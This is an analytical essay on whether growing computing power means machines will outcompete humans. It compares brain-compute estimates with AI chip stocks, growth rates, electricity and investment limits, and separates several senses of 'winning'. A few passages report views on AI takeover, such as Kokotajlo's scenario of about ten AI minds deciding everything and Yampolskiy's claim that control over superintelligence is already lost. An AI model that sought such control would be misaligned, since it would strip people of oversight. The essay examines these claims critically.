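# Whether machines will outcompete humans by sheer scale, and what it means to say that computers will win

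## The claim that computers will win, and what winning could mean

The argument from scale concludes that computers will eventually be more able than people, and so will win. It assumes that ability depends on the amount of calculation behind it. A human brain is about as large as it was tens of thousands of years ago, and nobody knows how to make it bigger. Computers have become faster for decades, and anyone with money can buy more of them. A version of the argument appeared in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, and AI researchers still repeat it, often in a single sentence. Readers of so short a version can easily miss that the argument has four premises, any of which could fail without the others, and that "win" can mean several things.

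### Compute, models and instances

Compute is the amount of calculation a system has available or uses. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps such as multiplying two decimal numbers. They measure computer speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A computer that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for one day does about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

AI developers use compute for training and inference. In training, software adjusts a model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, until its outputs on a large body of examples are good enough. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question, and each running copy is called an instance. The number of instances that can run at once is the speed of the hardware divided by the speed that one instance needs. With invented round figures, a data centre with 10^20 FLOP/s could run a million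 instances of a model that needs 10^14 FLOP/s each.

A developer who gets ten times as much compute can train a more capable model or run ten times as many instances of the old one. People who say that machines will win because compute is growing seldom specify which they mean. Counting operations also misses the gains from better algorithms, which get the same result from fewer operations. Effective compute is compute adjusted for those gains.

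An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms large groups of human experts at almost every task.

### From Butler to Duvenaud

The English writer Samuel Butler published the letter "Darwin Among the Machines" in *The Press* of Christchurch on 13 June 1863, under the name Cellarius. It is included in his *Canterbury Pieces*. Butler compares the lever, which he considers the ancestor of all machines, with the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern*, and contrasts that advance with the slow progress of animals and plants. He concludes from the difference in speed that the supremacy of machines over the world is "simply a question of time". He thinks people will then be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expects the machines to treat people kindly,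 because they will still need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce.

Butler's letter is partly a joke, and he ends it by demanding the destruction of every machine. But he already contrasts fast machines with slow biology. His argument rests on how quickly machines improve, not on their size, and he even remarks that they often shrink as they improve, as the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century did in developing into the watch. The idea that more hardware means more ability came later.

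Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, took up Butler's conclusion in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. He thought that once machine thinking had started, it would soon outstrip human powers, because machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, the novel into which Butler had worked the ideas of his letter. Turing's reasons, too, concern what a machine mind could do that a human mind cannot, and a computer of fixed size would have both advantages.

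Researchers today base the argument more on hardware. In 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of their field. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) contains the first 11 conversations released, including one with David Duvenaud, who works on machine learning at the University of Toronto. In *Interview with David Duvenaud* (2022), Gates asks whether the inhabitants of the distant future will be AIs or uploaded people, meaning human minds copied into software. Duvenaud replies that they will probably live on computers in either case, because a computer is "a much better substrate for scalability". He is comparing computers with brains as places to run a mind, so if he is right, biological brains lose, but minds that began as human might be among the winners.

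Elsewhere in the conversation, Duvenaud gave a rough timetable. Five or ten years after 2022, expensive AI systems would do some intellectual work, such as a lawyer's, reasonably well. Developers could copy the output of one good system many times, and white-collar workers would begin to lose their economic position. The money at stake would push down the cost of compute until, after another five or ten years, the compute in use matched that of "the top 10,000 most influential humans". Then everything would change quickly. He called the forecast vague and said it might well take 10 or 20 years longer.

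That forecast uses an odd yardstick. The 10,000 most influential people have influence because they hold offices, own things and have the trust of other people. Their brains are no larger than anyone else's, so they did not become influential by calculating more. Hardware with the computing power of 10,000 brains may therefore not have the influence of 10,000 presidents and company directors.

### The premises

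Written out, the argument runs:

1. The calculating capacity of a human brain is fixed, or changes too slowly to matter.
2. The compute available to machines grows and will go on growing.
3. Ability rises with compute.
4. A more able party displaces a less able one, or overrules it.
5. Therefore machines will win.

The first premise is hard to dispute for a single brain. Estimates of how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do a brain's work replace a vague "more than a brain" with a figure to compare hardware with. It is less clear who counts as the human side of the comparison. There are some eight billion brains, they cooperate, and their owners use computers. People with brains of the same size invented writing and calculus, so human ability has grown without larger brains. Butler himself came round to a similar view. "Lucubratio Ebria", which *The Press* printed in 1865, treats machines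 as extra limbs of the human body, and on that view their growth is human growth.

With the second premise the trouble is extrapolation. An anonymous computational neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig* (2022), another of Gates's transcripts, grants that AI capabilities are growing exponentially and replies that every curve which later flattens out begins by looking exponential. The point applies to compute as well. Suppose that compute at time t follows the standard S-shaped curve

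C(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))),

where K is the ceiling, r the early growth rate and m the date at which compute reaches half the ceiling. Long before m the curve is almost exactly K·e^(r(t − m)), a pure exponential. Someone who sees only that early stretch can measure r but cannot work out K, because a high ceiling with a late midpoint gives the same figures as a low ceiling with an early one. So decades of steady growth do not by themselves show how far growth will go.

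The same formula shows that the argument only needs K, the ceiling on compute, to be larger than B, the amount at which machines become as able as people. Compute does not have to grow for ever. The evidence that matters is therefore about what limits compute (the physics of chips, the supply of electricity, the money that investors will put in) and how far above or below B those limits lie.

AI researchers argue most about premise 3. Gates describes the scaling hypothesis to the neuroscientist as the view that today's methods might be enough to reach very general systems, given more compute, more money and better use of data. Even its supporters rarely mean compute alone. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, an AI researcher recalls listing seven things that matter, unlike many clever techniques. The list starts with raw compute but also includes the quantity of data, its quality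 and breadth, the length of training and a training goal that still works at very large scale. If any of these is lacking, more hardware may not help much.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google who trained in physics and neuroscience, once thought it naive to expect bigger computers to solve the problem of intelligence. In *What is Intelligence?*, a Long Now talk from October 2025, he recounts how Meena, a Google chatbot with a far larger model and far more training data than its predecessors, made him suspect that the key was "really just scale". Jennifer Prendki, a guest on a 2025 podcast from The Transmitter, disagrees. She holds that further scaling will give more of the same, and that AI developers should look to biology for what is missing. The neuroscientist had a similar worry in 2022, that success within a narrow domain does not show that a system has scaled to general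 ability, and that each advance takes many separate steps, any of which might be where progress stops.

These positions are closer than they sound, because more of the same could still mean steadily better scores on every existing test. Measuring performance as developers multiply compute can show whether scores rise, but the record on individual tasks is better evidence of whether some tasks stay out of reach at any scale.

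The fourth premise joins two claims with an "or", and they need different evidence. Data on wages, prices and employment can show whether cheaper machines drive people out of work. The same data are of little use for judging whether machines could overrule people, which depends on who can switch the systems off, who owns them and what the systems can do when their owners object.

### Four senses of winning

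Winning by performance means doing a given task better than any human, as a chess program does when it beats the world champion. The first three premises are enough to conclude that computers will win in this sense. People disagree about how far AI as a whole has got, partly because they use different standards. Agüera y Arcas told the Poggio Lab, a research group at MIT, that he finds it confusing when colleagues deny that current models have general intelligence. He concedes that the models are jagged, meaning strong at some tasks and weak at others, but says they are better than most people "at a lot of stuff". Gates's working definition is stricter, requiring a system to have the cognitive capacities to replace all current jobs, whether or not anyone chooses to replace them. A jagged system could meet Agüera y Arcas's standard but not Gates's, because a job usually contains several tasks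 and a machine that cannot do one of them still needs a person to do it.

Winning by abundance means exceeding the other kind in number, mass, energy use or length of survival. Bacteria far outnumber people without governing anything. Winning in this sense requires no ability, so the second premise is nearly enough to establish it. Humans may not be ahead by this measure now. Joost Rekveld, commenting on Butler's letter in *darwin among the machines*, doubts that humanity holds the supremacy on earth that Butler expects it to lose.

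Economic displacement means doing work so cheaply that people can no longer earn a living from it. A translator whose customers move to a program at a hundredth of her price has lost in this sense, even if her translations are better. The relevant comparison is therefore cost, which the premises don't cover. A machine that does a job very well but costs more than a worker's salary won't displace workers unless employers have another reason to prefer it.

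Winning control means deciding what happens to the other party, even against its wishes. A farmer has this kind of power over sheep, and Duvenaud means the same kind when he compares the future position of most people to that of monkeys today.

Either of the last two senses can hold without the other. Duvenaud expects a period of displacement without control, in which AGI is more useful than the average worker but may need a huge data centre, and so cannot completely dominate humanity. He thinks most people would be economically marginal even then, because employers would want to be rid of unruly and unreliable humans. In Butler's future, machines are in charge, but people are fully employed looking after them.

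A speaker can shift from one sense of "win" to another within one sentence. "Computers already beat us at chess, soon there will be more of them than of us, and then they will run things" moves from performance to abundance to control without giving a reason for the last step. In real speech the shift is less obvious. ArtsJournal's *AI Will Win, Of Course. The Question Is How Humans Will Adapt* quotes an interview from *The Observer* whose speaker says that technology may be advancing exponentially while people are "linear", that AI is clearly going to win, and that how people adjust will be a fascinating problem. An editor has added "against human intelligence" in square brackets after "win", which makes the claim one about performance. But people can lose at chess for decades without having much to adjust to. They would have to adjust to losing their incomes or their say in public affairs,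 and the quotation contains no argument that they will lose either.

Butler similarly treats the growing number of men who spend their days tending machines as a sign that machines are gaining ground. But shepherds have tended sheep for thousands of years without sheep gaining power over them. Butler adds that if people cannot bring themselves to destroy their machines, their servitude has already begun. People could not give up wheat either, but depending on a thing does not give it the power to decide anything. It may, however, give a great deal of power to whoever owns that thing.

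Some speakers do explain how large numbers of AIs would lead to control. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, describes to Luisa Rodriguez a future in which one to five companies each run one to three of their smartest AIs in a million copies. He counts all copies of a model as one mind and concludes that about ten minds would get to decide almost everything. His reason is that whoever controls all the AIs no longer needs humans. This argument depends on AIs displacing humans economically, so evidence about jobs is relevant to it. It remains unclear who would end up in control, since "whoever controls all the AIs" could be a company's directors.

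The word "already" can also change the claim. According to the editor's notes to an episode of the interview programme Triggernometry (2026), the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy believes that humanity has already lost the battle for control over superintelligence. He also urges developers, according to the notes, to turn to narrow AI before superintelligence becomes a reality, so he is predicting that nobody will be able to control such a system once it exists. By contrast, the claim that computers have already won at chess is about past games, which can be checked.

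## Brains and computers compared in numbers

### Why one brain cannot grow much

A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and holds some 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. A much larger brain would cause trouble at birth, because a baby's head has to fit through a pelvis suited to walking upright. It would also need a lot of food. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the brain makes up 2 percent of an adult's weight but uses 20 percent of the calories the body burns at rest, and 65 percent in newborns. The great apes, with 20 to 40 billion neurons, already have to spend up to eight hours a day looking for food. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a neuroscientist who counts brain cells across species, thinks human ancestors got past this limit only because they began to cook about 1.5 million years ago, which gave them more calories from the same food.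 Their brains grew from perhaps 40 billion neurons to 60 billion and eventually to 86 billion, or roughly one doubling in more than a million years.

Caesarean sections and plentiful food have eased both problems for many people, but wiring would still be an obstacle to bigger brains. In a bigger brain the neurons lie further apart, so the axons (the long fibres that carry a neuron's output) have to be longer and signals arrive later. A signal takes more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as to cross a honeybee's. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and increases signal speed by only about 40 percent. In species with larger brains, wiring also takes up a larger share of brain volume, which leaves a smaller share for the parts of the cells that do the calculating.

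Noise prevents neurons from being smaller and packed more closely. A neuron produces its electrical pulses with ion channels, protein valves that heat alone can open or shut. A thick axon has so many channels that a few accidents do no harm. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his colleagues calculated that in an axon 150 to 200 nanometres across, a single channel opening by accident can set off a false signal. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already fire about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would fire more than 100. Evolution can't switch to a different design, as engineers could, because it can only modify the embryo's existing building plan a little in each generation. These arguments make a brain a hundred times more powerful very unlikely, which is enough for the argument from scale, though they don't show that a two-kilogram brain would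 be useless.

The combined capacity of human brains has also grown more than sixfold since Butler wrote to *The Press* in 1863, because the world's population has risen from about 1.3 billion to about 8.3 billion. Far more of those people can read. A schoolchild with pencil and paper can multiply numbers that most adults could not multiply in their heads, and a company or a university lets thousands of people work on a problem that none of them understands completely. The population now grows by less than 1 percent a year, so a comparison with fast-growing hardware can treat the number of brains as constant. Education, tools and institutions may matter much more, but nobody knows how to express their effects in FLOP/s.

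### Estimating a brain's compute

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made a well-known early estimate of the brain's computing power in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998). He started with the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that do a similar job. The retina sends about a million signals down the optic nerve, each indicating an edge or movement at one place in the image, and updates them about ten times a second. A robot vision program of the time needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina would take 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second. Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

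Multiplying by size is the weak step in Moravec's estimate. He counts about 100 million neurons in the retina, and the brain has about 860 times as many. If he had scaled by neurons, his estimate would have been just below 10^12, a hundred times lower. Scaling by size also assumes that the rest of the brain needs as many instructions for its size as the retina does, which is a guess.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, treated the question at much greater length. Joseph Carlsmith wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and consulted more than 30 experts, as he notes in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). His main method starts from the brain's parts. Neurons pass signals to each other across contact points called synapses, and the calculation multiplies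 three quantities:

(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 signal per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP per signal) = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith argues that the brain's other kinds of signalling would add little to this estimate, and that the range already allows for learning, which changes the strength of synapses.

Carlsmith cross-checks the result in three ways. He applies Moravec's approach and extends it by comparing the visual part of the brain with modern image-recognition networks. He calculates how much computation physics would allow on the brain's energy budget, which gives a ceiling far above 10^17 FLOP/s. He also considers how much information the brain can move around. He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, which may be very hard to write.

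A machine could match people with much less than 10^15 FLOP/s if there are more efficient ways to do what the brain does. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers occupies a person's brain for several minutes, but a pocket calculator does it with a trivial number of operations. Other mental tasks may have similar shortcuts that nobody has found. A machine could also need much more than 10^15 FLOP/s if programmers never find a method as good as the brain's.

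Another measure, traversed edges per second (TEPS), covers communication. It is the rate at which a computer follows links between points in a huge network, and the Graph500 ranking of supercomputers uses it. In a brain, the neurons are the points and the synapses are the links, so each signal that crosses a synapse counts as one traversal. In 2015, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, multiplied the number of synapses by firing rates and estimated the brain's rate at 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

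Computers look far worse on this measure, because following scattered links means fetching data from distant memory while the arithmetic units sit idle. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, took first place in Graph500 in late 2025 with 4.1 × 10^14 TEPS, using 8,192 of its H100 chips. Those chips match about 16,000 brains in arithmetic, at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, but only between two thirds of a brain and 23 brains in TEPS. TEPS probably underrates computers running AI, since developers arrange their models as large blocks of multiplication to avoid scattered links. But FLOP/s overrates them, because it ignores data movement altogether.

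All of these figures rest on poorly known inputs. Neuroscientists can record from only a small sample of neurons, so the average firing rate is uncertain by about a factor of ten. The number of operations per signal is even less certain, because it depends on how much of what happens inside a neuron matters for thought, and neuroscientists don't agree on that. An experiment could settle the question only if somebody ran a simplified brain on a computer and it behaved like the original, which nobody has managed for a human brain.

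### When the totals cross

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were operating. Its *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by the peak number of 8-bit operations they can do per second, so a chip 2.3 times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100s. (An 8-bit operation works on numbers with few digits, which is usually precise enough for AI.) An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 of these operations a second, so all the chips sold could together do about 4 × 10^22.

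The count is an estimate, because most of the companies don't publish how many chips they sell. For Nvidia, Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides the revenue from each generation of chips by an estimated price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next one by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. They cover only specialised AI chips, not the world's phones, laptops and gaming cards.

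Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the 8-bit capacity of the stock grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, which is a doubling every 12 / log2(2.6) = 8.7 months.

Now let S be the stock and H the compute of all human brains. If the stock doubles every T months, it reaches S × 2^(t/T) after t months. It equals H when

t = T × log2(R), where R = H / S.

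With 8.3 billion brains, T = 8.7 months and a start at the end of 2025, the results are:

| FLOP/s per brain | All brains, FLOP/s | R | Doublings needed | Totals cross | Brains matched by the stock of end-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 8.3 × 10^22 | 2.1 | 1.1 | October 2026 | 4 billion |
| 10^15 | 8.3 × 10^24 | 208 | 7.7 | summer 2031 | 40 million |
| 10^17 | 8.3 × 10^26 | 20,750 | 14.3 | spring 2036 | 400,000 |

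In the last column, the AI chips of 2025 match half of humanity, the population of Canada or a medium-sized city, depending on the brain estimate. The dates vary much less, because a hundredfold error in the brain estimate shifts them by only log2(100) = 6.6 doublings, or just under five years. This is why believers in the argument from scale are seldom troubled by the uncertainty about brains.

Errors in the stock estimate matter even less. Counting only the 16 million operating units makes the estimated date of each crossing less than three months later, and a 1.5-fold error in sales shifts it by five months. If chips in use reach only a third of their peak speed, each crossing comes about 14 months later.

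The doubling time deserves more suspicion because the whole wait is proportional to it. In January 2026, Emberson estimated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A 7-month doubling time would bring the middle crossing forward to mid-2030. A 24-month doubling time would delay it until 2041, and a hundredfold error in the estimate for brains would then shift the crossing by more than 13 years.

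Sales of AI computing capacity have been growing more slowly. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Quarterly sales show a change of pace sooner than the accumulated stock does. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI calls it statistically insignificant and thinks it may be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, apply the nine-month doubling to the stock and project about 200 million chips by the end of 2028. If each were worth one H100, together they would match 400 million brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each, or about 5 percent of humanity.

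Changing the unit to traversed edges per second (TEPS) moves the dates further than any of the errors in the estimated stock of chips. If every 8,192 H100-equivalents could repeat Nvidia's Graph500 result, the stock at the end of 2025 would manage about 10^18 TEPS. It would have to double 17 to 22 times to equal all human brains. At 8.7 months per doubling, that would happen between 2038 and 2042.

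Peak operations are a rough guide to useful work, even among computers. Li's title refers to a second measure, which estimates how many requests the stock could serve at once when AI models work as agents, carrying out long tasks in many steps. The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes the assumed workload, in which a model already holds 262,000 tokens (word fragments) of earlier text in memory and processes about 1,000 new ones per request. Such work depends heavily on the size and speed of a chip's memory. The stock's capacity for it grew 4.6-fold in the same year that its peak operations grew 2.6-fold. In a test with one real model, though, Nvidia's GB300 delivered only about half of what the measure predicted. Nobody has estimated a human brain's capacity in these units, so they can't be used to date when computers overtake brains.

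### The same comparison in watts

Comparing the power used by brains and computers doesn't require an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s. A person at rest uses about 100 watts, and the brain accounts for a fifth of that, or 20 watts. All 8.3 billion human brains together use about 166 gigawatts (GW). The world's data centres, where most machines do ordinary computing, used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. That is an average of 55 GW, about a third of what brains use.

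AI accounts for part of that. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, citing Stanford University's AI Index 2026, gives 29.6 GW for AI data centres in late 2025. Chips account for 11.8 GW, and cooling, networking and other equipment for the rest. Such figures normally give the equipment's draw at full load, so average use is probably lower. Human brains together therefore used at least five or six times as much power as AI data centres.

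That lead could disappear soon. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in 2025 while its compute grew about fourfold, so it got about a third more computing from each watt. If the whole industry's efficiency improves at that rate and compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, AI's power use will nearly double every year and pass the brains' 166 GW around the middle of 2028. Computers would then have won by abundance, but the win would not be very impressive, because the world's electrical equipment already uses about twenty times as much power as the world's brains, mostly for heating, cooling and running motors.

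A more informative comparison is how much power a computer needs to do one brain's worth of operations. The AI Index puts the stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so each one uses about 690 watts for the chip alone and 1,730 watts with its share of the building's power. If a brain does 10^13 FLOP/s, a computer needs about 9 watts to match it, which makes computers already twice as efficient as brains. At 10^15 FLOP/s, it needs about 870 watts, or 43 times what a brain uses. At 10^17, it needs 87 kilowatts, enough to run dozens of homes.

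The crossing dates in the table assume that growth continues at its recent pace, but for the higher brain estimates the electricity required is enough on its own to make that doubtful. At 2025 efficiency, matching all human brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each would take about 7,200 GW, twice the world's average electricity supply. Even if computing per watt rises by a third every year, matching them in 2031 would still take about 1,400 GW. At 10^17 FLOP/s per brain, with the same yearly gains, matching them in 2036 would take ten times the present world supply.

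### How close brains are to the physical limit

Better chips would lower the requirement, and how much better they can get depends partly on whether the brain is already near the best efficiency that physics allows. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT × ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A brain that does 10^15 operations a second on 20 watts uses 2 × 10^-14 joules for each, nearly seven million times as much, which seems to leave enormous room for improvement.

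People who think the brain is close to the limit reply that Landauer's minimum is the wrong comparison. One multiplication erases many bits. A signal also needs much more than the minimum energy to arrive reliably, because heat would scramble a signal sent at the minimum, a problem Laughlin found in thin axons. Most of all, signals have to travel, and this communication takes up four fifths of the energy used by the human cortex (the brain's folded outer layer), according to Scientific American. A synapse stores and applies the strength of a connection in the same place, whereas an ordinary chip has to fetch that number from memory first. On this view, a machine can approach the brain's efficiency only by adopting a similar layout, and would then have little left to gain.

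Part of the dispute is about the physics of wires. Ordinary network cable carries ten billion bits a second over 100 metres for a few watts at each end, which is less energy per bit per metre than the minimum in some versions of the argument. Defenders answer that their formula correctly predicts the electrical properties of the tiny wires inside chips, which they consider the relevant case.

A more damaging objection is that the argument concerns the resources needed to run a circuit like the brain's, and nobody has shown that thinking requires such a circuit. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain that has to react quickly can take only a small number of steps in sequence, and it compensates by doing a vast number of things at once. A chip takes about a billion steps a second, so it could use methods that need fewer operations in total but must do many of them in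 sequence. Evolution could not have produced those methods in neurons, however efficient the neurons became.

Efficiency may also matter less than this debate suggests. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the 870 watts of a brain-equivalent at 10^15 FLOP/s cost about $760 a year, far below a salary in any rich country, so a machine much less efficient than a brain could still be cheap to run. Electricity would become a serious obstacle with billions of such machines. If chips can never be more efficient than brains, then at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, computers cannot match the total computation of all human brains until they draw at least 166 GW.

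### Equal operations and equal ability

Computers passed the estimated compute of a single brain long ago. In 2008 Roadrunner, a supercomputer at Los Alamos in New Mexico, became the first to exceed 10^15 FLOP/s. It ran simulations of nuclear weapons, and running it for longer would not have enabled it to hold a conversation. By Carlsmith's middle figure, a single H100 now has as much compute as two brains, but what it can do depends entirely on the model it runs. The estimates of brain compute assume the right software and leave out the compute needed to train it.

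In animals, as in computers, greater capacity does not always bring greater ability. A cow's brain is more than 100 times the size of a mouse's, but the cow is no cleverer. Much of a large animal's brain is used to control its large body. An elephant, for example, has 97 percent of its neurons in the cerebellum, a region that coordinates movement. A honeybee's brain weighs a milligram, yet the bee can find its way through mazes and landscapes about as well as many mammals. However, Gerhard Roth, a neurobiologist at the University of Bremen, found that intelligence across species correlates closely with the number of neurons in the cortex combined with the speed at which they communicate. This gives some support to the idea that ability rises with compute, but these animals share a basic design and evolution has fitted each brain to its work, neither of which is guaranteed for chips.

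Adding up all the world's brains is also misleading because no person or organisation can use all 8.3 billion of them, and most are occupied at any moment with seeing, walking, sleeping or looking after children. Chips are also used for other things, such as sorting advertisements. If the lowest estimate of brain compute is right, the world's AI chips overtook all of humanity in total compute in about October 2026, and daily life continued as before.

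## How long computing power can keep growing

### The factors behind the growth

The crossing dates in the last section assume that the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing at its recent pace. That pace depends on how much computing a dollar buys and how many dollars people spend. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates all three factors from past trends. Computing per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and spending has grown about 2.5-fold a year for one decade. The report puts the gain from algorithms at threefold a year. Researchers measure that gain by choosing a fixed result, such as the score that the image-recognition network AlexNet reached in 2012, and counting how many operations newer programs need to match it.

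Effective compute then grows 11.25-fold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3), which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. In their hypothetical, ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, so each AI instance running today could be replaced by more instances than there are people. Growth has lately been slower. The stock's peak capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, compared with the 3.75-fold that the first two factors alone would give.

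The spending factor matters most for how long the trend can continue, because budgets cannot outgrow the economy for long. The table shows how much more compute a year's spending would buy after ten years, calculated from the unrounded factors.

| Spending | Hardware only | Hardware and algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5-fold a year for ten years | 550,000-fold | 32 billion-fold |
| Grows for five years, then stays level | 5,600-fold | 330 million-fold |
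| Stays level from the start | 58-fold | 3.4 million-fold |

Genewein and colleagues make the last calculation more cautiously. They assume a combined gain of fourfold a year, which comes to about a millionfold in ten years. A job that needs $1 billion of compute today would then cost just under $1,000. In the less cautious calculation, hardware contributes only 58-fold to the total gain of 3.4 million-fold, and algorithms contribute 59,000-fold. So although the argument began with the growth of hardware, it depends mostly on software once budgets stop growing.

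Nobody knows how long algorithms can keep improving threefold a year. The data cover little more than a decade, and any fixed task must require some minimum number of operations. There is no sign of that minimum yet, since one recent estimate of the improvement for modern models is sixfold a year. Hardware has been improving for much longer, but Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that chip makers now need about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep up the same rate of progress. AI systems may take over some of that research.

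### Money

Technology companies spent more than $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, thought this could rise by another 75 percent in 2026, according to w.media's *Data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026). That would be growth by a factor of 1.75, well below 2.5. The world economy produces roughly $117 trillion a year. Starting from $400 billion, spending would exceed that amount in 2032 if it grew 2.5-fold a year, and in 2036 if it grew 1.75-fold a year.

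The IEA expects much slower growth. It forecasts about $4 trillion of investment connected with data centres by 2030, including power equipment, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). That averages $800 billion a year over five years, compared with $565 billion invested in data centres in 2025. If investment instead grew 2.5-fold a year from the 2025 level, the total over the same five years would be $91 trillion.

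Once AI took a large share of the economy, spending on it could grow only about as fast as the economy did, though AI might make the whole economy grow faster. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) reports that the capital spending of five technology companies, most of it on data centres, already exceeds the world's investment in oil and gas production.

### Electricity and grid connections

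The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centres' electricity use will roughly double between 2025 and 2030, to 950 terawatt-hours, or about 3 percent of world demand, and that use at sites built for AI will triple. In November 2026 the IEA put the 2030 total slightly higher, at 1,000 terawatt-hours.

These projections imply that compute will grow much more slowly. If each kilowatt-hour yields a third more computing every year, as it did at OpenAI in 2025, then tripling the electricity would give 3 × (4/3)^5 = 12.6 times the compute by 2030. Continued growth of 2.6-fold a year would give 119 times. At the slower pace, AI chips would match all human brains, at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, in about 2036, five years later than in the last section's table. Computers would also take longer to overtake brains in power use. At 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, all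 the world's data centres together, AI or otherwise, would use an average of 114 gigawatts (GW), compared with 166 GW for human brains.

Forecasters could be underestimating AI again, as satellite images suggest that construction has been extremely fast. The IEA tracks 93 large AI sites whose combined capacity rose tenfold in two years, to 17 GW in September 2026, and should reach about 50 GW when they are complete. But more optimistic forecasts for 2030 are not very different. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) cites a joint projection by Epoch AI and an energy research institute of 100 GW for AI worldwide if growth stays at its 2025 rate. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, the IEA expects 120 GW of new data centres by the end of the decade, three quarters of it for AI. With the roughly 30 GW that AI had in late 2025,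 AI's total would be about 120 GW. If AI's power use nearly doubled every year instead, it would pass 800 GW by the end of 2030.

Producing 3 percent of the world's electricity is technically manageable, but delivering it to particular places is difficult. Gillett argues that the United States already has enough electricity for its data centres but lacks the means to get it to them. TechTarget's *Power-constrained data architecture curbing AI ambitions* reports a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory finding that American power plants and storage projects completed between 2018 and 2024 took a median of more than four years from requesting a grid connection to operating. A data centre usually takes one or two years to build, but new transmission in Northern Virginia, the country's largest data-centre market, can take eight years or more.

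*Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (Sims, 2026) reports that American developers planned to open at least 16 GW of data centers during the year but had only about 5 GW under construction, though building normally takes 12 to 18 months. Analysts at Sightline Climate expected 30 to 50 percent of the year's projects to be late or cancelled. Some developers want to avoid the grid by generating their own power. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter, reports that 70 GW of such capacity has been proposed and 5.6 GW is under construction, and that the wait for gas turbines is five years.

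Most of these obstacles slow growth but have little effect on how far it can eventually go. More than 2,500 GW of projects, mainly power plants and storage but also some data centres, are waiting for grid connections worldwide, according to WAM's *IEA* (2026), a news-agency summary of the IEA's electricity report. The IEA thinks better grid technology and more flexible rules could allow up to 1,600 GW of these projects to connect fairly soon. Utilities can eventually build the lines that the rest need.

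### Chips and memory

A data centre with enough power still needs chips, and the shortage is often of memory and packaging rather than of the processors' own circuits. In advanced packaging, manufacturers join an AI processor to stacks of fast memory. The IEA expects shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment to last for years. High-end memory has a lead time of one to two years, which is short compared with that of a transmission line, but manufacturers are wary of building many new factories because the plants would sit idle if the boom ended.

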